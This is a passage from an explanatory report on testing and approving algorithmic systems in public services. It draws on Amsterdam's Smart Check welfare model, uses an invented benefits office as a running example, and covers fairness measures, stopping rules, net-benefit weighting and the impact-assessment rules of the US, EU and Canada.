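Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendation made no significant difference to how often judges were wrong. They couldn't measure the formula's own mistakes exactly, because no court had followed it automatically, so they calculated best and worst cases. For missed court dates and new violent crime, the formula alone would have made more mistakes than the judges, mainly by recommending bail for people who didn't need it. A large language model also did worse than the judges. The data were interim,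 and the researchers present the results as an illustration of their method, but the results fit Dyevre's (2026) review of research on AI in the courts, *Man and Machine*, which concludes that such aids have had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Once a trial is under way, it takes little extra work to compare people alone, the software alone, and people using the software, because the software can produce its recommendation for every case, whether or not anyone sees it. The results can also change what an organisation does next. If the software alone does better than people using it, the organisation should find out why people overrule it when it is right. If people alone do as well as people using the software, the software may not be worth buying.

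### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A staged pilot introduces the new process to a few people first and extends it only if the results stay within limits. It can reveal queues, technical faults and changes in behaviour that appear only in normal use. But unless some people stay on the old process, nobody can tell what would have happened without the new one. Amsterdam had this problem when it piloted Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate.

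Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of an investigation by three news organisations, describes the project from its start in 2019. Caseworkers were sending suspicious applications to investigators, who found no wrongdoing more than half the time. The city hoped a model would select fewer people for investigation and find more errors. It estimated that this would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. The model scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and past benefits, but not on gender, nationality or age.

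The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. It also consulted the Participation Council, whose 15 members include benefits recipients and their advocates. After three meetings, the city had cut the number of characteristics and removed age, but in March 2022 the Participation Council called for an end to the project. It argued that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also objected. The elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

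#### Measuring bias in the model and in the caseworkers

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results on three measures of fairness.

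| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. When groups differ in how many applications deserve an investigation, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. This measure can miss differences in the risk to honest people. If 90% of one group and 60% of another are honest, and the model wrongly flags 9% of each group, the measure shows no bias, but an honest person's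 risk of being flagged is 10% in the first group and 15% in the second.

The city also checked whom its caseworkers had wrongly flagged, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality. Without this check, the city might have assumed that the model had copied the caseworkers' bias.

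To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that deserved an investigation, it gave less weight to those from people of non-Western nationality and more to those from people of Western nationality. Among applications that didn't, it did the reverse. This made the model less likely to link characteristics common among migrants with errors. The reweighting removed most of the gap between nationalities on the old applications. In the city's internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

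The correction dealt only with nationality. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. De Zwart warned the city that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still treat migrant women unfairly.

#### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers used to, although the aim had been to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding the applications that deserved attention. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants.

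The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases deserved an investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports point out that the city could easily have raised the threshold. Nobody has explained the reversed bias as convincingly, though chance may have played a part, since 1,600 applications leave fairly small numbers in each group. A shadow test of the corrected model on new applications might have revealed both problems before they affected anyone.

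Accounts of the pilot also differ on the role of human reviewers. In the Pulitzer Center's version, a person reviewed the same applications as the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old way of choosing, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city's own Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, describes an employee who checked the applications the model had flagged. Such a check can correct a wrong flag, but it can't show whom caseworkers would have chosen without the model. Sending a random half of the 1,600 applications to caseworkers would have preserved the comparison.

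Members of the project team wanted to keep testing and improving the model, and their manager suggested another 12 months. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with so much bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Stopping was defensible because the model had failed on both accuracy and fairness. But stopping also returned applicants to a process that the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Because the city had measured the old process, it at least knew about this bias when it went back. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". The city has several times postponed a report it promised on bias among its staff.

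### Protecting people during the test

Every live test puts some people through a process that may be worse for them. MITRE calls this "testing in the wild" when those people don't know about the test or haven't agreed to it. It gives the example of an experiment on engagement in which the education company Pearson gave students different messages. Testers can reduce the risk in several ways, but some of these make the results less informative.

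#### Consent

Participants in the chatbot study gave informed consent, as people who volunteer for simulated use normally can. An ethics authority waived written consent for the breast screening trial. Women learned about the trial from their invitation letter and could opt out. Of the first 80,160 who came for screening, 127 did. Requiring written consent from each woman would probably have left a smaller and less typical group.

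Opting out is a weaker protection at a benefits office, because applicants may fear that refusing will look suspicious. The office should send anyone who opts out through the old process and hide the refusal from the person who handles the claim. It should tell applicants about the trial but needn't say which process each person gets, since knowing might change how they behave. If many people opt out, the results will apply only to those who stayed, so the office should compare them with those who left. Even a shadow test calls for a notice, because the software reads people's files and auditors may contact them.

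#### Human review

In the breast screening trial, a radiologist had to agree before the clinic called anyone back. Amsterdam planned three checks. One employee would decide whether a flagged application needed an investigation, another would investigate, and a third would decide the claim. Staff also received training on the risk of relying too much on the model. Because these checks came after the flag, they could prevent a wrong decision more easily than a delay. They also did less for applicants whose errors the model missed, because nobody looked closely at their applications unless an ordinary caseworker noticed something.

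Extra review during a test can make a system look safer than it will be in use. If two senior investigators check every flag in the trial and nobody does so after the launch, the trial has measured a different process. The office should either keep the extra reviewers after the launch or record each mistake they correct during the trial and report what would have happened without them.

#### Stopping rules

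A stopping rule states in advance which result will end or pause the test. The breast screening researchers expected two radiologists to find about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and feared that relying on one radiologist for most images might lower the number. They decided that they could halt the trial if the rate fell to 3 per 1,000, and calculated that they needed 80,000 women to tell the two rates apart reliably. Throughout the trial, they also checked that the share of women called back hadn't fallen below the usual 2.1%, which would have been an early sign that radiologists were missing cancers. When they reached 80,000 women, the rate in the AI group was 6.1 cancers per 1,000, and they continued.

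More frequent checks make a false alarm more likely. If each month's figures have a 5% chance of crossing the limit when nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The office can set a limit for the monthly checks that is harder to cross by chance, and keep the planned limit for the end. It can also treat a bad month as a reason to pause the test and investigate. The plan should give the power to stop the test to a named person other than the manager whose project depends on finishing it.

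#### Putting mistakes right

Before the first live case, the office should set aside money and staff time to undo wrong decisions. It needs a record of everyone whose case the new system influenced, so that it can find them if a fault is discovered months later. For a wrongful investigation, the repair might mean releasing the payment the same day, refunding any late fee on the rent, and removing the note from the applicant's file and from the next version's training data. The office could also write off any debt that an applicant builds up during the trial because the new process missed an honest mistake the old one would have caught. None of these repairs can give an evicted family their home back, so the office must prevent evictions by not withholding whole payments during the test.

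#### What a test is worth

Gupta and colleagues offer a way to think about which test to choose. The value of a test is the information it is likely to yield, minus the harm it is likely to do, minus its cost. A team can split the harm into parts, such as lost privacy and unfair treatment, and give each part a weight. In their notation, the team picks the test *a* with the largest value of

E(IG(a)) − Σ wⱼ E(EHⱼ(a)) − E(cost)

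Here IG is the information gained, EHⱼ is one type of ethical harm, wⱼ is its weight, and E means expected value. The researchers don't claim that anyone can measure these quantities exactly or in the same units. The formula is more useful as a reminder that the calculation should include harm done by the test itself, and that a test that can't change anyone's decision provides no information to weigh against that harm.

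They also warn that the expected harm is an average, which can hide who is harmed. The benefits office would run into this problem if it put a random half of its applications through the new process for a year. Judging by the shadow test, the 4,000 applicants without language difficulties would have 195 fewer false alarms than under the old process, and the 1,000 with limited command of the language would have 30 more. Overall there would be 165 fewer false alarms, so the trial would appear to do no harm.

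The office could instead run the live trial only among the 8,000 other applicants and keep the language group in the shadow test while the supplier works on the fault. The office would then learn less about how that group copes with the new process, but it could get some of this information without risk, for example by asking volunteers from the group to read the investigator's letter and explain what they would do next.

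## Deciding when some people gain and others lose

In the shadow test, the invented office's new software caught 30 more errors than the caseworkers and raised 390 fewer false alarms among most applicants, but 60 more among people with limited command of the language. More testing would make these figures more precise, but the official in charge would still have to decide whether to accept the trade-off. That decision requires a rule for weighing gains to some people against losses to others, and different rules can lead to different decisions.

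### Rival rules

One rule is to choose whatever does the most good in total. Supporters of driverless cars often reason this way. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a well-known argument that cars only 10% safer than human drivers should go on the road immediately, because delay would lead to more deaths. A bolder version would accept more deaths now if that brought forward a technology that would save more people later. Under this rule everyone counts equally, but it doesn't matter who loses. On its own, the rule would favour adopting the software for everyone over keeping the old process.

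A stricter rule is that no group may end up worse off. A 2020 European Commission report on automated vehicles, cited by Koopman and Widen, recommends that no category of road user should face a greater risk of harm, even if total harm falls. Such a rule protects people whom a majority could easily outvote, but it can preserve an existing unfairness. Suppose an old process wrongly investigates 20% of one group and 10% of another group of the same size, and a new one would wrongly investigate 14% of each. The new process is fairer and harms fewer people overall, but the rule would forbid it because the second group's rate rises from 10% to 14%.

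French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good"), which Global Railway Review describes as comparing a new system with an equivalent reference system. French regulations now use "equivalent" instead of "as good", and the principle is called GAME. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the state's technical service for guided transport, cites a 2017 decree as its legal basis. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME »* (2025) explains how to apply the principle to automated road transport.

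The 2025 guide allows a shortfall in one part of a system if a gain elsewhere makes up for it and the developer can justify the exchange. But the developer can't count lives saved when people switch from ordinary road transport to the new service. The guide's trade-offs are between pieces of equipment or operating rules, so the guide offers little support for setting passengers' gains against bystanders' losses. The reference system must also have run for at least two years with a good record, since matching an unsafe system doesn't make a new one safe. The benefits office should take this last condition seriously, because its present process raises four false alarms for every error it finds.

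Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed a similar test in 2017. It said that licensing was justifiable only if the technology promised less harm than human driving, "a positive balance of risks". Koopman and Widen argue that this is necessary but not enough, because risk may shift onto vulnerable people while the total falls. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines driverless cars cutting American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, with every victim a child on a school crossing. In a less extreme example, robotaxis are perfectly safe for their wealthy passengers but triple the risk to pedestrians who can't afford the ride.

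Such a shift may have happened in San Francisco. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that 11 of the fire department's 74 robotaxi incidents happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. But the district also has some of the city's heaviest demand for emergency crews, so robotaxis may simply meet more fire engines there.

Koopman and Widen also warn of what they call a risk subsidy. A car with automatic braking and a computer driver may be safer than the average car even if the computer driver adds risk, because the brakes remove more risk than the driver adds. The benefits office could overrate its software in the same way if it launched the software together with a clearer letter to applicants and credited the software with the effects of both.

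Koopman instead proposes setting a minimum standard for each concern and requiring a system to meet them all. One of his standards is that the system must not substantially increase risk for any identifiable group of road users. He rejects a single weighted score because it lets one group's concerns override another's. The office's separate limits work similarly. A limit still involves a trade-off, since a margin of 3 points accepts some extra wrongful investigations. Its advantage is that a large gain for one group can't justify exceeding the limit for another.

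British safety law also requires employers to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, quotes the Court of Appeal's 1949 definition, under which an owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner can decline a precaution only if the money, time and trouble are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* adds that any savings the precaution brings the owner are deducted from its cost.

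The office could take a precaution of this kind. Caseworkers could read the language group's 2,000 applications without seeing the software's choices, and the office could investigate only the applications that both selected. At six minutes each, the reading would take 200 hours a year. In the shadow test, the software wrongly chose 300 people in this group, and the caseworkers chose only 180 of them. Avoiding the other 120 full investigations would save about 1,200 hours, so the office could hardly object to the time the reading takes. However, the office would miss some errors that the software catches, and it needs a way to weigh these missed errors against the false alarms.

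### Net benefit

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced such a method for medical tests in 2006. It subtracts the false alarms from the catches, after multiplying the false alarms by a weight:

net benefit = catches − weight × false alarms

The weight expresses how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, derive it by asking a doctor how many biopsies they would do to find one dangerous prostate cancer. A doctor who answers ten accepts nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer, which gives a weight of 1/9. That doctor would recommend a biopsy to anyone whose risk was at least 10%. In general, if *p* is the lowest risk at which someone would act, the weight is *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

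In their made-up example, 100 of 1,000 men have a dangerous cancer, and a test finds 40 of those cancers and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900 men. If each false alarm counts 1/9 as much as a cancer found, the test's net benefit is 40 − 90 ÷ 9 = 30, which is as good as finding 30 cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. Doing a biopsy on everyone would score 100 − 900 ÷ 9 = 0, the same as doing none. The method always compares a test with these two alternatives, because an accurate test can still do less good than one of them.

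The office can ask how many applications someone would have to investigate to find one error. The table uses the invented results of the shadow test, in which the old process caught 300 errors and raised 1,200 false alarms, while the new one caught 330 errors and raised 870 false alarms.

| Investigations worth doing to find one error | Weight of a false alarm | Old process | New process | Investigating nobody |
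|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/9 | 167 | 233 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/3 | −100 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | −300 | −105 | 0 |

The new process is better than the old one at every weight, because it catches more errors and raises fewer false alarms. The weight does affect whether the office should investigate on this scale at all, a question it may not have meant to ask. The old process does more good than harm only if the weight is below 1/4, and the new one only if it is below about 3/8. At a weight of 1/2, investigating nobody is better than using either process. Investigating everyone would be better than the new process only for someone who thought a missed error at least 32 times as bad as a false alarm.

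These scores leave out deterrence, so the score of 0 for investigating nobody is probably too high. They also give every false alarm the same weight, although 500 of the old process's 1,200 were only informal checks. If an informal check had a weight of 1/10 and a full investigation 1/3, the old process would score 17 instead of −100. The new process would still score 40 if every case it chose led to a full investigation, but its lead would shrink from 140 to 23.

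Vickers and colleagues argue that, once the options are reasonable, a decision-maker should generally pick the one with the highest expected score, even if its lead isn't statistically significant. In their example, a person hurrying home has records showing that two bus routes average 30 and 35 minutes, and should take the quicker one. That is good advice when the choice affects only the passenger, who can take the other bus tomorrow. An office replacing a process has good reason to ask for stronger evidence that no group will suffer, because its choice is harder to reverse and other people bear the consequences.

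### A loss hidden in the average

At a weight of 1/3, the score for applicants with limited command of the language falls from −20 to −34, while the score for everyone else rises from −80 to 74. The combined score rises from −100 to 40, which hides the first group's loss. The share of honest applicants wrongly selected falls from 12.8% to 9.3% overall but rises from 12.8% to 16.0% in the language group, an increase larger than the 3-point margin.

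A lower weight on false alarms can hide the group's loss. The software catches six more errors in this group and raises 60 more false alarms, so it scores better than the old process at any weight below 1/10. At 1/20, for example, the group's score rises from 48 to 51, but its honest members are no better off. In medicine, the same patient faces the risks of a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy, so it makes sense to subtract one from the other. At the benefits office, catching an error mainly benefits taxpayers, and partly people who would otherwise have run up a debt, while a false alarm harms someone who made no error. The rate of wrongful investigation therefore needs its own limit, whatever the score.

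### Reject, repair, exclude or compensate

The official can reject the software, have it repaired and retested, use it for everyone except the language group, or accept it for everyone and compensate those who lose. The next table compares these options using the shadow test's results. The repair in the table is double reading by caseworkers and software, on the assumption that both would catch 48 of the group's errors.

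| Option | Errors caught | False alarms | Score at 1/9 | Score at 1/3 | Honest applicants investigated, language group | Honest applicants investigated, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 300 | 1,200 | 167 | −100 | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| Accept for everyone | 330 | 870 | 233 | 40 | 16.0% | 7.6% |
| Exclude the language group | 324 | 810 | 234 | 54 | 12.8% | 7.6% |
| Repair with double reading | 312 | 750 | 229 | 62 | 9.6% | 7.6% |

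**Rejecting** the software protects the language group but leaves the other applicants with 390 false alarms a year that the office knows how to avoid. Amsterdam made a similar tradeoff when it stopped using its welfare model and went back to caseworkers it knew were biased. Rejection makes the most sense when a system fails on nearly everything, as Amsterdam's did, or when nobody can separate the group it harms from the rest.

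Repairing the system looks best at a weight of 1/3, but the figures for double reading are a forecast. Caseworkers might choose differently once they know that a selection counts only if it matches the software's result. Any repair also needs a new test on new applications. If that takes six months and the office waits, the other applicants will have about 195 avoidable false alarms.

**Excluding** the language group means caseworkers keep choosing its cases by the old process. This option scores higher than accepting the software for everyone at any weight above 1/10, so people who want the greatest total benefit and people who want no group made worse can agree on it. But an honest applicant in the group would be about 1.7 times as likely to face an investigation as anyone else, whereas the risk is equal today. Applicants may also be wary of saying which language they read, and the city's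 lawyers would have to check that the city may legally treat them differently. Without a deadline, the supplier would have little reason to fix the fault.

The gains are large enough to pay for compensating the people who lose, which sounds fair. But the office would have to pay all 300 people in the group who had false alarms, because nobody can tell which 60 of those false alarms the old process would have avoided. It would also have to pay them without waiting for a complaint, and no payment could undo an eviction.

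In the invented case, the official excludes the language group for a year while the office tests double reading, and approves the software for the other 8,000 applicants. A live trial comes first to fill in the rows of the plan that the shadow test left blank.

### Why organisations abandon AI systems

Few organisations seem to have a set procedure for such decisions. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why organisations abandon AI systems. They found 91 cases in a public collection of AI incidents, and ethical concerns played a part in 81 of them. But 77 of the 91 systems were already in use when their owners dropped them, so the objections had come late.

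To learn about systems that never got that far, they surveyed people who work on AI. The 28 respondents described 12 abandoned systems, most of them dropped before release, and five more that they thought their organisations should have abandoned. Development problems, such as poor data or weak performance, contributed to 14 of these 17 cases, and ethical concerns to only three. Lack of money, time or expertise came up in nine. Most respondents reported no particular process for deciding whether to go ahead.

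The survey is small, and its respondents were volunteers recruited largely through professional networks. The incident collection has the opposite bias, because it records systems that caused a public controversy. The contrast between them therefore comes partly from the sources Chappidi and Singh used. Still, it suggests that a project may stop before release because it is failing or too expensive, while one that works well but harms a small group could go ahead until someone outside complains. A benefits office can reduce that risk by setting a date in the test plan when someone must decide whether to continue.

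Organisations may also return to systems they have abandoned. One of the 12 was a chatbot for people applying for public assistance, and the respondent said the organisation might resume work on it when staff had more time. An office that rejects a system should write down what would have to change before anyone proposes it again. Otherwise a new manager may revive it with the same fault.

### Who chooses the weight, and who signs

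*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) presents questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that help to identify who shouldn't decide alone. He distinguishes the people exposed to a risk, the people who benefit from it and the people who decide on it, and asks how much these groups overlap. He asks whether those at risk gain anything from it, whether they had a say and know the facts, and whether the decision-maker benefits from risks that others run.

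At the benefits office, honest applicants bear the risk and have little say. The manager gains if the project succeeds and the supplier gains if the office buys, so neither should set the weight. Testers shouldn't either, because how many honest people to investigate for each error found is a political question outside their expertise. The city council is a better choice because it answers to both taxpayers and applicants. It should set the weight in public, before anyone sees the results.

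The expert panel can inform the council by saying how many investigations one error is worth. Suppose the investigators say ten and the applicants say three, which gives weights of 1/9 and 1/2. Rather than simply averaging the weights, the council should note that both sides would prefer the new process to the old one overall but disagree about whether the office should investigate so many people. If members of the language group are unlikely to vote, the council may give their interests too little attention, which is another reason to keep the group's limit separate from the weight.

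A senior official outside the project then signs the decision, and must have the power to refuse. Testers sign only to confirm that the results are accurate. The signed record needs to include the rule and the weight, which group loses and by how much, and any dissent from the panel. It should also have an expiry date, so that continued use requires a new decision.

### Approval with conditions

The invented office's approval depends on several conditions, each with a named person responsible for it.

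#### Complaints

Applicants can complain by phone, with an interpreter, and advice charities can complain for them. Whoever answers can release a withheld payment the same day. The office counts complaints by group. Since many people never complain, staff also call 20 randomly chosen applicants under investigation each month and ask how the investigation is going.

#### Thresholds for withdrawal

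In *Testing and Evaluation*, the Pentagon's Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office asks teams whether they have set clear indicators for retiring a system. The benefits office needs such indicators because once staff are used to the software, each bad month will seem excusable on its own.

Based on the shadow test, about 7.6% of the honest applicants who use the new process each quarter (143 of 1,880) would face a wrongful investigation. The office will pause the software and look for a cause if the rate passes 10%, or 188 people, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The office will also pause the software if even one eviction follows a wrongful investigation. If the rate stays above 12.8% for two quarters, the office will withdraw the software, because applicants will be worse off than before.

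Koopman points out that past data predict performance less reliably after each software update or expansion to a new area, and one bad update can reach every car at once. The office therefore runs each new version on the stored shadow-test cases before installing it and checks the results for each group.

#### A way back

An office can't credibly threaten to withdraw software if nobody can do the work without it. Excluding the language group helps, because caseworkers will still choose cases from 2,000 applications a year. Handling the other 8,000 without the software would take about 800 staff hours a year, or 15 a week, which the office keeps in reserve. The office's contract lets it leave without losing its records, and once a year it switches the software off for a week to check that the old process still works.

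### Loss of skill

Even with enough staff, returning to work without the AI may fail if caseworkers have forgotten how to spot an error. The best-known evidence of this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 study reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues examined what happened when doctors at four Polish centres worked without this help after it had become routine.

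The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors did 1,443 of these examinations. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). A shorter test, or one that measured only how well doctors did with the software, would have missed this.

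The study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. Nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, and the two periods were in different seasons. The patients examined without AI may also have differed from those in the earlier period, although the decline remained after a statistical adjustment. The study was the only direct evidence of skill loss that the review found.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and in 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%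 without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were no better or worse at the end than at the start.

The two studies measured different things because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the examinations without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary, but their trial is too small to rule out a lasting one. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the trial counted polyps by size instead of confirming adenomas in a laboratory.

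This is enough reason for a benefits office to check, but not enough to reject the software. Twice a year, each of the 30 caseworkers could spend five hours choosing cases from 50 old applications with known outcomes, without the software's help. If the office randomly picks which caseworkers continue choosing cases for the language group, it can compare them with colleagues who now rely on the software, a comparison the Polish study lacked. The first round must happen before the launch, because the office can't measure the caseworkers' original skill afterwards.

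## Checking whether the vetting was done properly

The invented office based its approval on a file of lists, logs, test results and panel notes. A city auditor, a judge or the next manager may have to decide whether to trust that file without having taken part in the work. They cannot repeat a year-long shadow test, but they can check whether the office met its official requirements and whether the documents support the decision.

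### What official rules require

US federal agencies must follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget also known as M-25-21. Its main safeguards cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to government services. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. The assessment must state the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes" and the potential effects of using AI and of not using it. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system then reviews the assessment. The reviewer's comments stay in the file and go to the official who signs to accept the risk.

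A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. People must be able to opt out "when possible", and the agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risk overall or "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver. Reviewers should look closely at pilots, because a wrongful investigation harms a family as much in a pilot as it does later.

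An agency may also decide that a use isn't high-impact. OMB accepts that AI can contribute to an important decision without being a principal basis for it. A federal agency with software like the invented office's might argue that the software only picks cases for investigators to decide. That argument is weak, because selection alone can lead an investigator to hold back someone's rent money.

*Article 27* of the EU AI Act will require public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must identify "the categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" and the specific harms those people could suffer. They must also describe how people will oversee the system and what will happen if harm occurs, including how people can complain. Article 27 doesn't require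 them to show a benefit or to compare the system with present practice.

The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July (Fazlioglu, 2026, *Rewriting the rules of AI*) moves the start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that Article 27 covers (Council of the EU, 2026). The amendment also lets organisations reuse parts of the data protection assessments they already write. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this could become a shortcut that narrows the new assessments to data protection. The invented office's software, for example, could handle everyone's data lawfully and still wrongly select 16% of honest applicants with limited command of the language.

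Canada's federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a questionnaire with 65 questions on risk and 41 on ways to reduce it. The answers determine the system's impact level, which determines the safeguards it needs. The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish the results before the system goes into production. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the AIA tool* includes the question "What are the client needs the system will address?" and another about how the team identified those needs.

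The international standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. The Council of Europe's HUDERIA (2024) is a method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Both are voluntary, so a reviewer can hold an office to either one only if the office has agreed to follow it, perhaps in a contract.

| Document | Status | Affected people | Expected benefit | Comparison with existing practice |
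|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, OMB | Binding on US federal agencies | Effects on the public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties; no list of groups | Required, with metrics or qualitative analysis | Required |
| Article 27, EU AI Act | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Required, by category and group | Not required | Not required |
| Algorithmic Impact Assessment, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | Binding on Canadian federal departments | Clients and their needs | "positive impacts on clients and Canadian society" | Expected improvements, but no measured baseline |
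| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | Voluntary | Individuals, groups and society | Covered alongside harms | Left to the organisation |
| HUDERIA | Voluntary | People whose rights are at risk, with a process for engaging them | Not the focus, which is risk | Left to the organisation |

An agency could satisfy M-25-21 without identifying applicants with limited command of the language as a group. A European office could satisfy Article 27 by identifying them and describing the harm, without learning how often its caseworkers already cause the same harm. Reviewers should therefore treat compliance as a minimum and also check for whatever the applicable rule leaves out.

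### Federal agencies at the April 2026 deadline

OMB gave agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to put the safeguards in place for high-impact systems or stop using them. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies to find out what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had met every requirement and had paused or discontinued any use that fell short.

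Other agencies had gaps. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither answered nor posted an updated inventory. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and identify them from biometric data. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but it had known about the deadline for a year.

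Three uses left the high-impact category and no longer needed the safeguards. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system, and the Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory. These changes may be right, since an assistant that helps staff write documents is seldom a principal basis for a decision about anybody. But a reviewer can't tell from the new label why the agency changed it. If the use belongs to a category that OMB presumes to be high-impact, an official must explain the change in writing, and the reviewer should ask for that explanation.

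A reviewer can learn little about the quality of the vetting from even a complete inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists nine fields on risk management for high-impact systems in use. Staff answer eight of them, including whether the agency tested the system before deployment, by choosing from a list, and describe potential impacts in their own words. None of the nine covers the comparison with existing processes, so a reviewer has to get the impact assessment itself to check it.

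Compliance with earlier federal AI policies was weak too. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions those policies required. She also says M-25-21 dropped some protections that were in the memorandum it replaced, including public notice in plain language and the right to opt out. She expects smaller agencies to struggle most, because each agency now has to design much of its own process and some have few people who can do this.

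### Answers too thin to judge

The Pentagon had already found that a completed form can reveal little. In 2022, 11 companies tried worksheets on responsible AI while building prototypes for the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. The unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* estimates that each worksheet takes about two to six hours at each of the planning, development and deployment stages. Some companies' first answers were so short that nobody could properly judge whether the project met the guidelines. The military often lacked the staff or tools to monitor systems after launch, and its project teams rarely budgeted for this.

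At those rates, a company would spend 6 to 18 hours on the worksheets. That may be enough time to write down evidence it already has, but not to collect much more. In the invented office, auditing the extra cases in the shadow test alone took 3,600 hours. The Defense Innovation Unit also acknowledged that completing the process meant only that people had raised and recorded the problems, not that they had solved them.

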